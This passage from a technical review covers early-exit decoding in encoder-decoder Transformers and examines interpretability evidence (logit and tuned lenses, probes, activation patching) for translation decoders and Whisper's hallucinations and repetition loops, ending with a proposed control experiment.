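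The alternative is to compute the missing states later. *DEED* (Dynamic Early Exit on Decoder; Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) stores every state it computes. When a token enters a layer, that layer also processes any earlier positions that haven't been through it yet. If position 1 stopped after layer 3, position 2 stopped after layer 2, and position 3 needs all six layers, then layer 3 processes positions 2 and 3 together, and layers 4 to 6 process all three. Tokens already written don't change, even if the upper layers would have predicted different ones. For a given prefix, the later token can therefore use the same states as in the full model, and wrong exits are the only remaining source of error.

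Tang and colleagues used models that answer questions about images containing text. All decoder layers share one unembedding, and each lower layer has an adapter in front of it, a linear map followed by layer normalisation. The adapters resemble a tuned lens, but they learn together with the decoder, and the target is the reference answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_n+\mathcal{L}_N$$

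With 12 layers, the final layer counts 13 times as much as any other. Without the additional term, its accuracy suffers, and it has to handle the most difficult tokens. On questions about scanned documents, with a score for how closely the spelling matches the correct answer, the results were:

| Method | Score | Decoder time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, all 12 layers | 81.5 | 104.3 ms |
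| Early exit, copying upwards | 71.4 | 90.9 ms |
| Early exit, computing later | 81.9 | 46.1 ms |

Both early-exit methods used the same trained network, so copying lowered the score by about ten points here, compared with almost nothing in CALM. Tang and colleagues describe the older method as copying key and value features, which also failed badly for Schuster and colleagues. If Tang and colleagues' baseline worked that way, that could explain the larger drop, and the drop wouldn't be evidence against copying the states themselves.

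*Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (Bae, Ko and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence against copying. It used the same kind of oracle as CALM with models of different sizes. On dialogue summaries, copying lowered the score by 0.67 points for T5-small and 1.24 for T5-large. On two datasets with longer outputs, it lowered the score of LongT5-base, a T5 variant for long texts, by 7.99 and 4.69 points. These datasets also differ in subject and model, so length may not be the only cause. The cosine similarity between the exit state and the final state also fell, from 0.913 for T5-small on dialogues to 0.686 on the worst of the long-output datasets, although both states gave the same top token.

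Even after a token's prediction settles, the upper layers may therefore still add information at that position that later tokens use. Like Tang and colleagues, Bae and colleagues compute the missing states later. Their method lets tokens exit at one fixed lower layer and processes the waiting tokens together as soon as some token needs the full decoder. On dialogue summaries with a confidence threshold of 0.9, this scored 48.89, compared with 46.35 for copying the states.

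Filling in the skipped layers later also takes computation. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies decoder-only models, warns that this can use up the entire saving from stopping early as the output gets longer.

### One wrong word and the rest of the sentence

A wrong exit also changes the text that later predictions depend on. If the decoder exits too early when translating "The dog" into German and outputs the neuter article "Das", it can't continue correctly with "Hund", which is masculine. It has to output something ungrammatical or switch to a neuter noun such as "Tier" (animal).

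Schuster and colleagues measured such effects by changing a single token in an output and letting the full model generate the rest. When they inserted the model's tenth-ranked token, earlier changes made the final text differ more from the normal output. Inserting the first layer's top token changed the text much less, because that token was usually right.

Longer outputs are more likely to differ from the full model's. Suppose each exit gives the same token as the full model 99% of the time when all earlier tokens match. At the average lengths in the CALM data, the whole output would then be identical for 95% of answers (5 tokens), 68% of translations (39 tokens) and 44% of summaries (82 tokens). The differences may be slight, though. Schuster and colleagues give the example of "wonderful and long" becoming "long and wonderful".

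Since early mistakes do more harm, they made the threshold stricter at the start:

$$\lambda_t=0.9\,\lambda+0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}$$

Here $t$ is the position, $N$ is the maximum length and $\tau$ controls how fast the threshold falls. With $\lambda=0.8$ and $\tau=4$, it falls from 0.82 to 0.72 over the text. If the threshold didn't fall, a small step towards faster decoding could reduce the similarity to the full model's output by more than ten points.

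### Trained to exit, or read afterwards?

All the encoder-decoder models discussed so far were trained with a loss at several or all decoder layers. This changes the states that a readout is meant to examine. In an ordinary decoder, layer 3 only has to produce a state that layer 4 can use. A loss at layer 3 also trains it to produce a translation.

In the ordinary six-layer model of Xu and colleagues, layer 3 was less than half as accurate as the top layer, whereas in the jointly trained model of Elbayad and colleagues, block 3 translates as well as block 6. The languages and measures differ, but the difference in training surely matters more. The jointly trained model scores 33.2 BLEU when stopped at block 1, close to the 33.7 of a standard model with only one block, so it in effect contains several smaller translators. Tang and colleagues likewise found that also using the loss at every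 layer during pre-training raised the first layer's accuracy by 3%. These results show that a decoder can learn to settle early, but an ordinary decoder may not.

Results from decoder-only models support the same conclusion. According to *AdaDecode* (2025), applying the final unembedding to intermediate layers mostly gives low probabilities for the tokens the model goes on to write. New output layers, trained while the model stayed frozen, did much better. But *SpecBound* (2026) also used trained output layers and found low layers that were highly confident in wrong tokens, particularly where the right token needed many layers. A confidence threshold can't catch such errors. Early exit may still be feasible without retraining, since *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) cites River-LLM, a training-free method with reported speedups of 1.71 to 2.16 times on mathematics and programming.

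If early exit failed in an ordinary model, the cause would also be unclear, because it could be a poor lens, a poor confidence measure or the missing states. *TIDE* (2026) describes a mode that rules out missing states by running all the layers but taking the token from the exit layer. In a translation model such as NLLB-200, this mode would measure the harm from wrong tokens. To measure the harm from missing states, one could have an oracle pick each token's saturation layer and the decoder copy that layer's state to the layers above. None of the encoder-decoder experiments above ran both tests on an ordinary model.

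### Newer results for translation and speech

The speedups that made early exit attractive for translation have not held up well in larger models. Bae and colleagues tested CALM on German-English translation with T5-large, requiring 99% of the full model's quality. Only a threshold of 1.0 met that requirement, and it gave no speedup. Their own method ran at 1.07 times the full model's speed. On the three kinds of summaries where CALM was slowest relative to the full model, it ran at 0.65 to 0.85 times the full model's speed, partly because measuring confidence takes time.

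Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, report better results than CALM. Their method multiplies an exit's confidence by a learned estimate of its reliability and adjusts the threshold while the model is in use. On German-English with T5-large, the full model scores 39.19, CALM 37.84 and their method 38.62. Averaged over six tasks, including translation, the speedup is 1.70 for CALM and 2.10 for their method, but the paper's main results don't give a separate speed for translation. The full-model scores for all six tasks are identical to those of Bae and colleagues. Bae and colleagues used LongT5-base for two of the tasks, but Bajpai and Hanawal list T5-large for all six, so it is unclear whether every row comes from the same model.

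In speech recognition, early exit has mostly meant leaving the encoder early. *Splitformer* (2025) adds output layers to intermediate encoder layers and trains them jointly. Neither this method nor the experiments of Shim and colleagues with Whisper's encoder skip any decoder layers. *SPAR-K* (2026) states that earlier work on early exit in speech had covered only encoders. Apparently no one has yet tested whether Whisper's decoder could stop at around layer 25, where its predictions seem to stabilise.

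*Whisper-Flash* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up Whisper without relying on its intermediate predictions. It trains a separate two-layer network to propose eight tokens at once from the encoded audio and the decoder's states for the accepted text. Whisper's full decoder then checks all eight in a single pass. On the LibriSpeech test sets, this processed 3.16 and 2.85 times as much audio per second as greedy decoding, with identical transcripts. Direct access to the audio contributed most to the speedup. Every accepted token still goes through all of Whisper's decoder layers, so the speedup is not evidence that the upper layers are unnecessary.

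## How can one tell whether a readout shows what the model uses?

Early exit tests whether the finished text survives without the upper layers, but it doesn't explain what a single reading means. Suppose a chart of a 12-layer translation decoder has "Hund" on top from layer 8 upwards. People might take the chart as evidence for any of four claims, and each claim needs its own kind of support:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
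|---|---|
| The layer-8 state contains information about the dog | A probe recovers it on new sentences, and does much worse on a model with random weights |
| A given readout can extract it | The readout gives "Hund" for new sentences about dogs, but not for sentences about men |
| Layers 9 to 12 use it | Changing that information in the state changes what these layers add |
| The output depends on it | The same change makes the decoder write a different word |

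On its own, the chart shows at most that a readout can extract the word. Each claim in the table can be true even if the one below it is false. For example, the first claim held but the second did not at layer 1 of the six-layer English-German decoders, where Xu and colleagues' trained projection recovered words that the logit lens missed.

The order isn't strict, because the residual stream carries the layer-8 state up to the unembedding. The output can depend on that state even if no later layer uses it.

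### Readable, but no longer usable

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found states that a lens could read but the model could hardly use. They trained small Transformers that run the same three layers repeatedly. The input was a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "Anna, mother, employer, city", and the model had to name the entity at the end of the chain. In one type of model, the logit lens can read the entity reached after each step at the position of the corresponding relation.

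The researchers copied the state for the entity reached after the second step to later positions and measured how well the next step continued from it. A freshly computed state scored 0.650. After the state went through more rounds of the loop, the logit lens still named the right entity 96.9% of the time, but the score was 0.038. Adding a single direction that distinguishes fresh states from old ones raised the old state's score to 0.698, and subtracting that direction from a fresh state lowered its score to 0.031. Whether the next step could use the entity therefore depended on a property that the lens doesn't show.

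Liang and colleagues tested whether any push of that size would have had the same effect. They used a second type of model, in which a similar replacement had reduced the accuracy of a step to 9.4%. A push in the correct direction restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a push of the same size in a random direction left it at 9.4%. The models are tiny and their task is artificial, and a translation decoder, unlike these models, doesn't reuse its layers, so the result proves only that such states can exist.

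Another of their tasks illustrates how later layers can use information without the output depending on it. Each step multiplies a running value by a given number, adds 1 and, in one version, keeps the remainder after division by 50. In that version, if the next number is 2, the running values 3 and 28 both lead to 7. Replacing 3 with 28 in the state would change the next step's input but not the answer, so an experiment that recorded only answers would not detect that later layers use the running value.

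In this version of the task, models also gave correct answers even though the logit lens recovered the early running values only weakly. A model can treat 3 and 28 as the same value if they lead to the same result. If an intermediate value is missing from a chart, the model may not have needed to keep it.

### What token predictions leave out

A state can also contain much that never appears among the top tokens. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models that process both images and text whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and requested a one-word answer. They then trained probes to predict other facts about the picture, including whether the object was large or small. For a model called Qwen3-VL-8B, the results for size were:

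| What the probe received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 89% |
| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 81% |
| Highest final logits, two per layer of the model | 81% |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" only | 56% |
| Nothing (chance) | 50% |

The final "yes" and "no" logits give almost no information about the object's size, but a few dozen other logits from the same layer do. A chart of only the top one or two tokens therefore omits information that the unembedding extracts. Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that such probes don't show that the model used the object's size to answer.

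Glazer and colleagues report another example, from Whisper. They collected 800 recordings, half speech and half music, noise or other sounds, and concentrated on sounds for which Whisper had invented coherent words. A linear probe on the decoder's state at the last token distinguished speech from non-speech perfectly at layers 10 to 28. So the decoder produced words for non-speech sounds even though its state apparently contained the information that they were not speech.

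However, the last state also reflects the text the decoder has just written, and Whisper often invents the same text for different sounds. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran it on 8,732 short clips of city sounds, and 55.2% of the transcripts were just "so". A probe could do well by recognising such texts without any information about the audio. Using teacher forcing to give the decoder the same text with a speech recording and with a noise would show whether the probe detects information about the audio or only recognises the text.

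### Two probes for hallucinated transcripts

Glazer and colleagues also trained a probe to detect bad transcripts from the decoder's state at the end marker. On LibriSpeech audiobook recordings it was right 93.4% of the time at layer 22, its best layer. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, examined the same model, Whisper-large-v3, and found weaker signals at lower layers. The two studies measured different things:

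| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Audiobooks | Company earnings calls |
| Positive examples | Transcripts with the highest word error rates | Transcripts in which people marked invented text |
| Negative examples | Transcripts without errors | All others, including those with misheard words |
| Number | Stated as 400 | 3,611, of which 858 positive |
| Metric | Accuracy | AUC |
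| Best result from the end marker | 93.4% at layer 22 | 81% at layer 14 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 50%. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common hallucinations are. In the 2026 data, a detector that never flagged a hallucination would have an accuracy of about 76% but an AUC of 50%. The figures of 93.4% and 81% are therefore not on the same scale.

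The labels matter even more. The 2025 probe had to separate only perfect transcripts from the worst ones. A high word error rate isn't the same as hallucination, since an unfamiliar accent or a list of rare names can produce many errors without any invented text, so that probe detects poor transcripts in general. The 2026 probe had the harder task of distinguishing invented text from ordinary mistakes. When Jasiński and colleagues compared three kinds of detector, the 12% of hallucinations that all three missed were almost all single added words such as "was" or "The".

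The 2025 paper describes a set of 400 recordings, 150 without errors and 200 with the highest error rates, but these add up to 350. Neither total fits the results. Test accuracies of 0.622, 0.878 and 0.922 correspond to 56, 79 and 83 correct out of 90, and training accuracies of 0.571 and 0.838 correspond to 120 and 176 out of 210. The probe therefore probably used 300 recordings, perhaps 150 of each kind, which matches the stated split of 70% for training and 30% for testing. Glazer and colleagues repeated the count of 400 in the version published at AAAI.

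If the test set had 90 recordings, the probe classified about 84 correctly at layers 22 and 31, 83 at layer 28 and 81 at layer 10. That would not make layer 22 special, because different results on one or two recordings could change the order. The perfect training accuracy at several layers also means little, because each state has 1,280 numbers, and in that many dimensions a linear boundary can almost always separate 210 points, whatever their labels.

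The 2026 study is larger and kept each speaker's recordings together when dividing the data, so the probe couldn't score better by recognising a voice. A linear probe reached its highest AUC, 82% at layer 15, using the average change between successive states instead of the state at the end marker. The middle layers hardly differed from each other, while layers 0 to 5 and 27 to 31 were clearly worse. A classifier that received the whole sequence of states reached 87.6% in cross-validation and 85.0% on the separate test recordings. Both studies suggest that information about transcript quality is spread over many layers, but neither shows that the decoder uses it.

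### From a probe to an intervention

To find out whether such information matters to the output, one has to change it. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, first trained probes on Whisper's encoder states to predict which non-speech clips would produce invented text. They then altered the states while the model ran. The simpler version computes the average state $\bar{h}_N$ for clips without hallucinations and $\bar{h}_H$ for clips with them, and adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference at every position:

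$$\tilde{h}=h+\alpha\,(\bar{h}_N-\bar{h}_H)$$

The more successful version used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each state as thousands of features, only 50 of which are active at a time. The researchers weakened or strengthened the features the probe relied on most, then converted the result back into a state. On clips not used for tuning, Whisper-large-v3's hallucination rate fell from 86.88% to 27.33%, while errors on real speech rose slightly.

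This intervention is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the output depends on these features. But a clip counted as a hallucination whenever it passed Whisper's filter, which combines the probability of a "no speech" token with the average probability of the written tokens. The intervention could therefore lower the hallucination rate by changing these two values, even if the decoder still wrote the same words. The result also shows how the decoder responds to an artificial change, which may be larger than any it receives in normal use.

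### Stopping Whisper's repetitions

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from a different run. Glazer and colleagues define it so that the replacement can also be partial:

$$\tilde{a}_C=(1-\alpha)\,a_C^{\text{orig}}+\alpha\,a_C^{\text{ref}}$$

Here $C$ is the component, such as one layer's cross-attention, and $\alpha=1$ replaces its output completely. They used patching to study the loops in which Whisper repeats the same words. In one case, a speaker says "hey" ten times and the transcript contains it hundreds of times.

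The test set had 102 Japanese and English recordings that tend to cause such loops. In each of the 32 decoder layers, the researchers replaced the output of cross-attention, self-attention or the feed-forward sub-layer, either with the output from a clean recording without repetition or with zeros. Patching cross-attention at layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and layer 18 resolved a further 13%. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward sub-layers had no measurable effect. Within layer 18, patching only head 13 of cross-attention reduced repetition by 78.1%.

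Most patches had no effect, so a random disturbance is evidently not enough to stop a loop. The result also shows a limit of the logit lens. What cross-attention adds at layer 18 can determine whether the transcript gets stuck, but a chart of top tokens would show nothing of interest there, because the lens does not give the final token a noticeable probability until around layer 20.

The 78.1% figure for the single head is less clear, because no whole number of recordings out of 102 gives that percentage (79 would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%). It may refer to a subset of the recordings or to the amount of repeated text. If the head alone works about as often as all of layer 23, then many loops must have at least two places where a patch can stop them. The paper also describes the head as one of 640 in the model, but this counts only the decoder's cross-attention heads, and the decoder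 has another 640 self-attention heads.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) also supports the idea that loops come from the decoder. When 30% of the signal was masked, 86% of the words inserted by a small version of Whisper belonged to repetition loops. The share was below 2% for wav2vec2, which has no decoder that reads its own output. A decoder alone doesn't cause loops, though. Qwen3 had almost none, while Granite-Speech, which compresses the audio heavily before its language model receives it, had 49–57%. This difference would fit the patching result if loops begin when the decoder gets too little information from the audio.

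Glazer and colleagues propose that loss of contact with the audio triggers a loop and that self-attention keeps it going. During a loop, the vectors that layer 18 adds through cross-attention start out long and then shrink, while those from self-attention stay long. But patching self-attention in one layer leaves it working in the other 31, which may be enough to sustain the loop, so the absence of an effect from patching doesn't show that self-attention is unimportant.

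### Counting the damage

Wang and colleagues found a large effect from decoder self-attention by intervening more broadly. They switched off heads by number, apparently in all 32 layers at once, and measured how often Whisper invented text for the clips of city sounds. They also measured word error rates on two sets of ordinary speech:

| Heads switched off | Clips with invented text | Errors, clean speech | Errors, difficult speech |
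|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 removed about three quarters of the inventions, but errors on clean speech rose by two thirds. The heads' effects also aren't additive. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more inventions than switching off head 1 alone, and adding head 0 to the best three increased both inventions and errors on clean speech. A head's effect depends on which other heads are working, so removing it alone doesn't measure a fixed contribution to the inventions.

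If a comparison of interventions leaves out word error rates, the most drastic intervention can look like the best one. *AURA* (2026) compares two methods that edit Whisper's activations on the same kind of clips. After 25 rounds of training, the two methods had similar rates of invented text (0.97% and 0.93%), but their word error rates on clean speech were 15.21% and 4.40%, respectively.

Glazer and colleagues suggest that engineers could suppress repetitions at the components the study identified "without degrading core performance", but their experiment doesn't test this. They report how many loops stopped, but a patch that made the decoder stop after three words would also end a loop. They don't report whether the resulting transcripts were correct, or what the same patches do to recordings that Whisper already transcribes well.

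### "White lice" and the number of attempts

The same question arises with words that sound alike. Glazer and colleagues generated 700 spoken sentences in which one word is unexpected but resembles a more likely one, such as "white lice" where most people would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the outputs of encoder and decoder components with those from a run on white noise, and counted how often some patch restored the spoken word:

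| Where the patch was | Whisper, of 153 errors | Qwen2-Audio, of 251 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |
| Either | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |

Surprisingly, noise in the encoder makes Whisper more faithful to the sound. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder contains information about what is likely in context, which can override what the speaker said.

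But the 130 corrections don't come from one patch. An error counts as corrected if any of the encoder patches restored the word, and there were many to try. The encoder has 32 self-attention and 32 feed-forward sub-layers. If each of the 64 patches had a 3% chance of correcting a given error, independently of the others, at least one would succeed in

$$1-0.97^{64}\approx 86\%$$

of cases. If the search also covered the encoder's 640 attention heads, a chance of 0.27% per patch would be enough to reach 85%. Real patches aren't independent, because some errors are easier to correct than others, so the average success rate per patch may well be higher. Still, 85% could arise even if no single component had much to do with the errors. A fairer test would choose a component on half of the sentences and report how many errors it corrects on the other half.

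The paper also reports no results for the 547 sentences without such an error. These results matter because "rice" and "lice" may be almost tied, so that a small disturbance can change the output in either direction. For example, a patch might correct 20 of the 153 errors but turn "lice" into "rice" in 5% of the other 547 sentences, adding about 27 new errors. If the patch instead left most of the correct sentences unchanged, that would be good evidence that the component favours expected words over spoken ones.

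Even if changes to the encoder reliably corrected the error, that wouldn't show that the bias arises there. White noise affects the encoder's information about the whole sentence, including the words that make "rice" likely, so the decoder might have less context and rely more on the sound of the ambiguous word. One could patch only the part of the recording that contains the ambiguous word, then only the rest. If patching the rest corrected the error, one would still have to find out whether the encoder or the decoder had combined the context with the word.

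For independent support, Glazer and colleagues trained probes on the encoder to tell apart spoken words from different categories, such as fruits and clothing. They report an average accuracy of 85.6% at the last layer over 66 pairs of categories, but the 11 categories in the appendix allow only 55 pairs. The probes may partly recognise sounds instead of meanings, since countries were the easiest category and many country names end in "-ia". Academic subjects, many of which end in "-ology", reached only 73.0%, so endings can't fully explain the results. Invented words with the same endings would be a useful control.

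### A proposed test for a translation decoder

None of these experiments tests a readout of a translation decoder. The following test is a proposal, and its results are hypothetical. It uses the 12-layer decoder of NLLB-200 and two English sentences, "The dog sleeps" and "The man sleeps". Both German translations begin with "Der", so the decoder can receive the same language tag and the same first word for both. Suppose the logit lens shows "Hund" from layer 8 upwards for the first sentence.

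| Control | Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the source and keep the prefix | Layer 8 now gives "Mann" | The reading depends on the source |
| | Layer 8 still gives "Hund" | The prefix or a bias of the lens produces the reading |
| Give the decoder layers random weights and train a new reader | The reader does much worse | Training made the word easier to extract |
| | The reader does about as well | The reader itself learned to translate |
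| Compare the logit lens with a tuned lens | Both give "Hund" from layer 8 | The reading doesn't come from training the lens |
| | Only the tuned lens gives "Hund" at layers 5 to 7 | The word is there in another form, or the lens is predicting it from other clues |
| | Only the logit lens gives "Hund" at layer 8 | The logit lens may be biased, or the tuned lens badly trained |
| Insert the layer-8 state from the run about the man | The decoder writes "Mann" | The state already contains what decides the word |
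| | The decoder writes "Hund" | The layers above can still take the word from the source |
| | The decoder writes something else | The patch has probably disrupted the decoder |

The source swap is the cheapest control. At layer 0 the two runs must give identical readings, because no cross-attention has happened yet, so any difference there is an error in the code. Above that, the top token is a crude measure. It is better to take the logit $z_\ell$ of each noun at layer $\ell$ and calculate

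$$S_\ell=\big[z_\ell^{\text{dog}}(\text{Hund})-z_\ell^{\text{dog}}(\text{Mann})\big]-\big[z_\ell^{\text{man}}(\text{Hund})-z_\ell^{\text{man}}(\text{Mann})\big]$$

where the superscript names the source. If the logits for "Hund" and "Mann" at layer 5 are 1 and 2 with the dog and 0.5 and 3 with the man, then $S_5=-1-(-2.5)=1.5$. "Mann" ranks first in both runs, but the source already makes a difference. A lens that always adds the same amount to the logit for "Mann" doesn't affect $S_\ell$, because the amount cancels out.

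For the control with random weights, the new reader should learn to predict the same German words. A score above chance is expected, since the random encoder of Xu and colleagues still allowed a score of 23.66%, so only the gap between the trained and random models' scores counts. One should also compute saturation layers for the random model, because Lioubashevski and colleagues found that even an untrained GPT-2 settles its top tokens roughly in order.

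When only the tuned lens shows "Hund" at a low layer, comparing lenses can't distinguish a change of coordinates from a forecast. Patching can help, especially when done at each layer in turn. Inserting the state from the run about the man must leave "Hund" in place at layer 0, where both states are the same, and must produce "Mann" at layer 12, where only the normalisation and unembedding remain, so the output switches somewhere in between. If it switches at layer 5, the state determines the word before the logit lens can show it. If it switches only at layer 10, the source could still change the result at layer 8, even though "Hund" already ranked first there.

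Patching the whole state also transfers information that the lens doesn't read. A narrower patch would change only the state's component along the difference between the unembedding rows for "Hund" and "Mann", and a change of the same size in a random direction would serve as a control. If the full patch produces "Mann" and the narrow one doesn't, the word depends at least partly on something outside the direction that the lens reads. If the narrow patch produces "Mann", the change may have passed through the residual stream to the unembedding without layers 9 to 12 using it. Comparing what each of those layers adds with and without the patch would show whether they used it.

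To check the patch itself, one should also patch in a state from "The dog is sleeping", which should leave "Hund" unchanged. If it doesn't, the patch is too disruptive to interpret. The test should cover many noun pairs, chosen before anyone looks at the charts, and should record the rest of each translation as well as the noun. If the decoder writes "Der Mann" and then fails to produce "schläft", the patch has changed the noun but also damaged the translation.
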